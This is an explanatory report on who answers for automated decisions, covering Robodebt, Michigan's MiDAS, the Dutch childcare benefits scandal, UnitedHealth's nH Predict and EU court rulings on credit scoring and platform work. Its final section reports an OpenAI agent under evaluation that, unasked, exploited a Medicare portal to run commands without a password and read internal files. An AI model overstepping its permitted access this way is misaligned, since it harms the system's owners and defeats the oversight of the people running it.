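Two other limits are more important. First, the directive's ban on platforms using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health protects only those who count as employees. Second, the directive covers only digital labour platforms, which organise individuals' work at a customer's request. An ordinary warehouse is not such a platform, so a picker whose employer's software sets her pace will usually get none of these rights from the directive, even if the software is stricter than a delivery app.

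Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), citing a report by EUobserver, adds Lithuania, for a total of four of the 27 member states by the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

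Germany missed the deadline without having published a draft. Its labour ministry said the government was still coordinating its position and would present a draft soon, according to dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistle-blower directive late. Such cases take time, and in the meantime most of the roughly 43 million people who do platform work in the EU have only the protection they had before.

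Spain's experience suggests that a law may not be enough. In 2021 Spain classified food couriers as employees and set rules on algorithmic transparency. Just Eat hired its couriers directly, and Uber Eats used subcontractors. Fernando García, a Glovo courier and campaigner, told EUobserver that Glovo, the largest platform, kept treating its couriers as self-employed and began to change only in 2025. Glovo's parent company said that Glovo had always complied with the rules. Spain's social security administration disagreed and in 2025 demanded €450 million from the company.

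## How errors were found and corrected in benefits and health insurance

Governments have corrected their own systems no faster than Spain enforced its courier law. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed benefit recipients for false debts for more than four years. In 2012, the Dutch tax office began treating parents as fraudsters over small mistakes, and many were still waiting for proper redress in 2024. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped its automatic fraud decisions in under two years, but took another two years to review them. In all three places, an official inquiry or review later found that the government had been wrong. A fourth case, over an American health insurer's use of a tool called nH Predict, is still in court, and no judge has decided whether the insurer did anything wrong.

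### What produced the errors

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department often had only an annual figure from the tax office. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the department spread that figure evenly over the year and compared it with the income people had reported while on benefit. It then treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

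Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so she appears entitled to only A$150 in each fortnight she was on benefit. The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

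The computer did the division correctly every time, but averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits don't have them. Whiteford adds in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student could claim benefits until she graduated and then start a job in the same tax year.

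The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) identified supposed fraud by unemployed claimants and set penalties. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and covered claims dating back to 2007. When records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant questions, and it could enter a finding of fraud if no answer arrived in time. A claimant who missed the questions because they had moved house could therefore be found to have committed fraud.

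In the Netherlands, the tax authorities wrongly treated parents who received childcare allowance as fraudsters for filling in a document incorrectly or paying too little of their own share of the costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious and stopped allowances without giving reasons. They read the law as requiring them to reclaim the whole allowance after even a small lapse. For example, a parent who received €9,000 but paid only €800 of her required €1,000 share could have to repay the full €9,000.

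UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that replace the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with six million others to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. Families who sued in November 2023 allege that the company relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement to stop paying for nursing care. UnitedHealthcare, the insurance business, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

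### Where Michigan's 93% comes from

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time. It comes from a state review requested by Sander Levin, a member of Congress, according to a January report by the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud.

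Those 22,427 cases were not a random sample. In May the Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had handled them alone, whereas staff had taken some part in about 28,000 others. By then the agency had reviewed about half of this second batch and reversed about 44% of the findings it reviewed. On the same day, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases the agency had reviewed that year. If the agency reversed the rest of the second batch at a similar rate, about two-thirds of the fraud findings in the two batches were wrong.

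So the 93% covers only fraud findings that no employee had checked, although InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* applies it to all the cases MiDAS "looked at". The figure excludes unemployment claims in which the system found no fraud. A reversed fraud finding also doesn't prove that the agency had paid the right amount, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

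The lower error rate in the second batch suggests that staff prevented some mistakes, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the reviewed findings involving an employee were still wrong.

A state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls the other 92% an error rate, but it covers only people who appealed. The figure is close to the 93%, but applying it to the second batch would have given about twice the actual error rate.

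### Who gave warning

People outside the organisations, often those who dealt with claimants, drew attention to the errors. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, Australia's financial regulator, summarises the official inquiry. In 2017 Whiteford warned about averaging, though he thought then that the department couldn't possibly be doing it. In Michigan a claimants' advocate, Steve Gray, exposed the flaws in MiDAS, and Bridge Michigan reports that a later governor appointed him to run the agency.

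The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of parents in 2017. Renske Leijten, an opposition MP who pursued the affair, argued in DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020) that the tax office had deliberately ignored warning signs. In the UnitedHealth dispute, the news site Stat published its investigation of nH Predict the same month the families sued.

The agencies had little reason to look for errors, because the errors looked like success in their accounts. A false debt that someone pays brings in as much money as a real one. Australia's government had presented Robodebt as a budget measure. In Michigan, the fund that holds penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which MIRS News Service links to MiDAS. A manager who saw those figures could easily have concluded that the state was catching more fraud.

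Official watchdogs did not reliably make up for this. Several oversight agencies looked into Robodebt while it was running, but the scheme continued. Australia's royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, criticised both the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's in its final report, according to extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Dutch parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020).

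### Why appeals find few errors

People can usually appeal against a wrong decision, and an organisation may measure its mistakes by the number of successful appeals. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions and 4% of them, or 4,000, are wrong. If 10% of the people who receive a wrong decision appeal and 75% of them win, the office corrects 300 errors and 3,700 remain.

Most of those errors go uncorrected because so few people appeal. A tribunal that found every mistake put before it would still correct only 400. Doubling the share of people who appeal would lead to 600 corrections, even with the tribunal as it is. An office that wants appeals to work should therefore review its letters before its tribunal.

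The success rate on appeal also says very little about how many decisions are wrong. Compare two invented offices, in which some people with correct decisions appeal as well and all of them lose:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 400 | 400 |
| Of those, successful | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 100 | 100 |
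| Success rate on appeal | 60% | 60% |
| Errors that stand | 3,700 | 39,700 |

Offices A and B look the same to the tribunal because each has 500 appeals, of which 300 succeed. But office B makes ten times as many mistakes. Only 1% of the people affected by them appeal, compared with 10% in office A, perhaps because office B's letters don't explain how. To learn its error rate, an office has to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody challenged. A few hundred files would be enough to show which office makes more mistakes.

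People in these cases had good reasons for not appealing. Dutch parents did not know what they were supposed to have done wrong. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people accused of fraud proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Someone who received a Robodebt notice might have needed payslips from 2011 to disprove the debt.

Patients in nursing facilities also have to appeal while they are ill. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, as described in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, Dale Tetzloff was recovering from a stroke when the insurer stopped paying after 20 days. He won another 20 days on appeal, which would count as a success in appeal statistics, but his doctor had recommended 100. His further requests failed, and he paid about $70,000 over the next ten months.

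### What the Medicare appeals show

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. According to its June 2026 report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 19 insurers denied 12% of the requests they decided in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. NaviHealth, which handled half of all requests, denied 14%, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials.

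Patients appealed 180 of every 1,000 denials and won 171 of those appeals. The other 820 denials went unchallenged, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong. The inspector general concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody had appealed.

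*Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, suggests another reason for the high overturn rate. If an insurer upholds its denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it easier to concede them all, including some it could win. In that case, even the 17% would be too high.

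KFF's other figures are inconclusive. Insurers overturned only 43% of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals, so they don't concede every appeal. But those stays cost much more, about $24,000 and $43,000 in traditional Medicare compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility, which gives insurers more reason to defend a refusal. The high overturn rate for nursing facilities is a sound reason to inspect the unchallenged denials, but it can't show how many of them were wrong.

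The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has the same weakness, because it is based only on denials that were challenged. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the figure to the complaint, which used the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. By those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and it would be unknown how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

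The inspector general's figures can't be used to confirm the 90% either, because they cover requests to enter a facility, whereas the families complain that UnitedHealth stopped paying for patients who were already in one. The inspector general's summary also doesn't mention nH Predict.

### Winning a case without changing the process

A successful appeal reverses one decision but leaves the process that produced it in place unless someone with authority concludes that the process itself is wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Robodebt scheme remained in place until 2019, even though Australia's administrative tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous first-tier decisions. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep sending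 letters to other people.

Cancelling only the debts that people challenge can be profitable. Suppose an agency uses a faulty method to raise 10,000 debts of A$2,000 each, and 200 people take theirs to a tribunal. If the agency cancels those 200, it gives up A$400,000 and can still collect A$19.6 million. This can happen without bad faith, because officials may see the 200 cases as unusual. But each concession removes a dispute that might have led a higher court to rule on the method.

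American courts usually expect people to finish the internal appeals process before they sue. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that it deliberately stops patients from ever finishing by approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). UnitedHealth asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not completed their appeals, but in February 2025 he allowed two claims to go ahead.

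Correcting a process doesn't repair past cases. Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, which protected new claimants, but people the system had already accused had to wait for reviews that the state didn't finish until August 2017. An organisation that discovers a faulty rule therefore needs to fix the rule and also go back through its files to find affected people who never complained.

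### What finally stopped them

Ending Robodebt required a ruling from a higher court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. Unlike the tribunal's rulings, this one could not be confined to one person's case.

The highest administrative court in the Netherlands had long accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law and abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), then established what had happened, and the government resigned the following month. Parliament ordered a further inquiry into how it could have happened, which published its findings in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law") (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024).

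| | Practice began | Public warnings | Practice ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | By the end of 2016 | November 2019 |
| MiDAS (automatic fraud findings) | October 2013 | 2015 | August 2015 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2012 | 2017 | 2019 |
| nH Predict at UnitedHealth | July 2019 | November 2023 | Court case pending |

Australia and the Netherlands each carried on for two years or more after the warnings, while Michigan stopped within months. Michigan may have stopped sooner partly because its agency had to satisfy federal officials as well as its own state government. But federal pressure is better documented for the later review than for the decision to stop. The Guardian attributes that review to concerns raised by Levin and other federal officials. In February 2017, the settlement of a federal lawsuit made the new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment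 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

The UnitedHealth case may not establish whether nH Predict was accurate. The part of the case that remains concerns a promise in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI review board assessed it. The company does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because the judge considered them irrelevant to whether the promise was broken. The outcome could therefore depend on whether doctors really decided the claims, and the families could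 win or lose regardless of how good the predictions were.

That order did not settle whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. The judge noted a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. A policy change at the same time could also explain the rise, which is one reason the court allowed the families to see documents dating back to 2017.

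### Redress

Robodebt victims brought a class action against the Australian government in 2019. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that a 2020 settlement covered more than A$720 million the government had unlawfully claimed, another A$400 million in unlawful demands, and A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total cost of repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

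Changes to how government makes automated decisions have come more slowly than the money. The Robodebt royal commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with power to monitor automated decision-making. Nearly a year later, that body did not exist, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*.

Holding individuals to account has also been slow. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. According to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals*, the anti-corruption commission reversed this decision after its inspector found that its head had a conflict of interest and should have withdrawn. The investigation then heard 39 witnesses in private. An opinion article, Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us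 all*, complains that accounts of the investigation's findings "all but exonerated" a former minister and a former senior official.

Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million to people after reversing fraud findings against them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Part of the money came from the fast-growing penalty fund. The refunds did not cover losses such as an eviction or bankruptcy in the meantime. Claimants sued for such losses in 2015, and the state agreed in 2022 to settle for $20 million.

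A committee headed by the former minister Piet Hein Donner first advised Dutch ministers to give parents their benefits back but not compensation, because it thought the tax office had acted within the law. After the parliamentary report, the government promised much more, at least €30,000 for each family, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. Three years later, one couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

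Compensation can also go to people who were not wronged. In June 2026, NL Times reported on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't really victims (*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that comes to €600 million. A flat payment is faster than examining every family's history, but it reaches more people who suffered no injustice. Stricter checks would have saved money but kept real victims waiting even longer, and officials who had wrongly suspected thousands of parents were understandably reluctant to suspect them again.

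The UnitedHealth families have received nothing through the courts so far. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), filed in August, their lawyers seek repayment of part of the premiums, arguing that customers paid for a review by clinicians and did not get it. The court has not yet decided whether the case can cover all affected customers or only the people who sued.

### What was policy and what was the algorithm

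A useful test is whether clerks following the same rule by hand would have made the same mistake. With Robodebt they would have, because the rule was simply to average income, for example by dividing A$26,000 by 26. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law, and better software would not have made it lawful.

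Automated selection could influence which Dutch parents officials investigated, and the use of nationality made that selection discriminatory, but the size of the debts came from the policy. Clerks would have reclaimed €9,000 over a missing €200 even without automated selection, because their superiors read the law that way. The second inquiry, as described in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), blamed stricter fraud legislation for tough action against what were often innocent mistakes.

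The answer for Michigan is less clear. Two years before the state introduced MiDAS, its governor signed laws restricting eligibility for benefits, and Gray later said that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". Human investigators at a strict agency would probably have accused some honest people too. But they could hardly have reopened six years of old claims so quickly, and an investigator who found fraud in nearly every file might have started to doubt the method.

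In all three government schemes, people had to prove their innocence. The agency started from a mismatch in its records, and the claimant had to explain it or lose the money. A computer can produce another accusation with almost no work by the agency, while each reply may take somebody days. Making people prove their innocence also means that those who lack evidence are treated as guilty. If the Australian department had needed payslips before it could raise a debt, it would never have raised most of the false ones.

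The governments also removed staff who might have noticed errors. Robodebt ran with little or no human oversight, MiDAS had no human backup for its automatic findings, and Dutch budget cuts reduced access to help for people who struggled with forms. A caseworker who phones a claimant can learn in five minutes that she worked for only half the year. The second batch of Michigan cases is a reason not to expect too much from staff, but claimants still needed to be able to reach someone.

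Ignored rulings were mainly an Australian problem. In the Netherlands, the courts supported the harsh policy for years, so parents who appealed could lose even when they had been treated unfairly. American insurers do reverse their decisions on appeal, but the inspector general found no sign that this had fixed the initial reviews. It recommended that the agency running Medicare address whatever was going wrong in them, and the agency neither accepted nor rejected that advice.

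Whether nH Predict passes the clerk test depends partly on a management target. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. If the families prove that the target worked as they allege, a more accurate model would not have solved the problem. A prediction of 20 days might be right on average for thousands of patients, but an employee would still have had to risk discipline to extend the stay of a patient who couldn't yet walk.

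## Whom courts and regulators hold responsible

UnitedHealth's customers knew whom to sue, because the same group sold them insurance, owned the developer of nH Predict and stopped paying for their care. More often, the work is split among a developer, a deployer and an employee. Critics of delegating decisions to AI warn that responsibility may then fall on the wrong person or on nobody. Courts and regulators have dealt with several such cases and have usually held someone responsible, most often the deployer.

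### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations use information about people. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

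Two companies might try to avoid these rules by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase the data she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

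The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this division in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The judges relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, so Article 22 applies to the agency. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

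The court didn't say how strong the influence must be. Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores. The first refuses 98. Staff at the second ask for payslips and refuse 55. The score clearly decides the outcome at the first bank but probably not at the second. The agency's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers behave. If a bank's employees follow the score because of automation bias, it can count as a decision by the agency even though the agency offered it as advice.

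The judges also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person affected never objects. But they did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that they left the German court to establish whether the score had determined this refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied.

### What a company has to explain

A later case shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her showed very good credit, although its actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay the €10 a month.

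An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that a woman scored by an agency needed the data about her, the formula and the value the agency had assigned to each factor. To check that these were accurate, she would also need a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not satisfy that right by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggests that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

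A rejection letter might say, "We would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for two years instead of four months." An applicant who has lived there for six years would spot the mistake at once, but might learn nothing from a page of formulas. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

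An explanation can still be false, and the person who receives it can rarely tell. The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because her very good rating contradicted the refusal. If the agency had wrongly told her that her rating was mediocre, she might have believed it.

She also had to persist for longer than most people would over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court had ruled in October 2019 that the agency had failed to explain its decision, and that ruling was final. The city authority responsible for enforcing it then refused to act, although the agency had told her nothing more. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court, and the Viennese court still had to apply the CJEU's ruling.

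### When human review is only symbolic

Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so a company may be able to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Uber relied on this argument in Amsterdam when drivers from the United Kingdom challenged its decisions to close their accounts for suspected fraud.

De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that software looked for signs of fraud, a specialised team investigated them, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. Uber won at first because the district court accepted this explanation and found the human intervention meaningful.

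In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found on the facts that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. The law firm BDK Advokati's commentary *Uber judgment* explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A rule that two employees must agree does not meet that standard if neither has the knowledge to question the software.

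The court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three drivers, but did not find this for a fourth. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, describes a case in which Uber's risk team spoke with the driver before making its final decision. That probably explains the different result. A conversation can also give a reviewer information that the software lacks.

In a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked for their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", among other data. The court again required human checks to be more than token. WageIndicator reports that it ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. These rulings gave the drivers access to information but no compensation for lost work. Uber was slow to provide the information, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of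 Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000 that October for failing to comply.

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without adequately informing them, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The authority found that no human intervened when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French data regulator. Uber says that its policies include human review and that it will appeal.

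A regulator can examine how a company treats all its drivers, including those who never complained, whereas the drivers in Amsterdam had to bring their own cases. A foundation is now trying to do something similar in court. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay and assigns rides. If that claim succeeds, a platform could no longer assume that it may automatically cut off a driver's income as long as it leaves the account open.

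### The deployer's chatbot and the vendor's ranking

Deployers have had little success blaming their own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the airline's website said he couldn't, and the airline refused him the discount.

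Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary consumer law and would apply equally to a printed leaflet. The customer had unusually good evidence because he had kept a screenshot of the conversation.

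It is less clear when the vendor is responsible. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that its screening tools had discriminated against him. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) notes that his case is unusual because he sued the software company instead of the employers.

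American discrimination law mainly regulates employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin decided that the law might treat Workday as an employer, though not as an employment agency, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The argument is that Workday became employers' legal agent when they delegated part of their hiring to it. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

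On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed most of an expanded case to continue, including claims under Californian law by people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, those claims could continue because the applicants alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools in California, so that the scores and rejections came from there. At this stage the judge considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, and she has not found that the software discriminates.

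Workday says, much as SCHUFA did, that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools don't make the decisions. On 10 November it asked the judge not to let applicants sue as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's account of the company's filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

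Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is only weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications fail and people who have joined a lawsuit over their rejections will report many failures from both groups. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the features, but Workday says that the data the applicants obtained don't include age.

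The same figures show why applicants find it hard to prove that the software scored them. About 18% of those employers used a disputed feature, so any one rejection probably came from an employer that didn't. But someone who applied to ten of the employers, chosen at random, would have about an 87% chance of including at least one that used such a feature. Many people could therefore correctly believe that the software had scored them at some point, without being able to identify any job where it had.

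### Contracts made by software

When software places an order, the law usually treats the order as the user's own. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A retailer whose software orders 400 crates can't normally refuse to pay on the grounds that no employee approved the order.

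Courts in many countries will not enforce a contract against someone who made a serious mistake if the other side knew about it. This rule is harder to apply when a program makes the contract, because a program cannot know about a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Most of the judges held that the exchange had no right to do so. They looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the trading program, and found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake.

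That approach works less well for an agent built on a language model than for a program that follows fixed rules, whose author can foresee in general how it will behave. Suppose the retailer's agent misreads a message and orders 4,000 crates. If the supplier reasonably believes the order is genuine, the retailer will probably have to pay, since it gave the agent access to its account. But if the supplier's own agent accepts an order that any salesperson would have questioned, a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. Whoever wrote that agent's instructions may never have thought about oversized orders, and perhaps nobody saw this one.

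The retailer might also try to recover the money from the agent's vendor. Its chances would depend largely on their contract, and software vendors commonly limit what they owe for errors. A small retailer that can't negotiate those terms is likely to bear the loss, even when the vendor was better placed to prevent it.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and told the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and the organisation affected had no contract with OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by the Australian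 Computer Society, reconstructs the events from government emails and messages.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

Responsibility for this was easy to assign because OpenAI had developed the model, chosen the task and run the agent. It could not blame a vendor or a customer. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

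At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent to gain unauthorised access, and Kwon described the breach as accidental. If intent is required and nobody at OpenAI had it, the law could treat the company more leniently than a person who had typed the same commands. Claims for compensation don't always require intent, but the government would have to identify a loss, such as the cost of investigating the breach and taking the portal offline.

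The hearing and the documents showed that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not learn of the breach until 84 days after it happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so the company waited at least 29 days before telling the agency. On 10 September it emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read the email until the next day. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

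Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Australia probably learned about the breach only because the company responsible looked for it and reported it.

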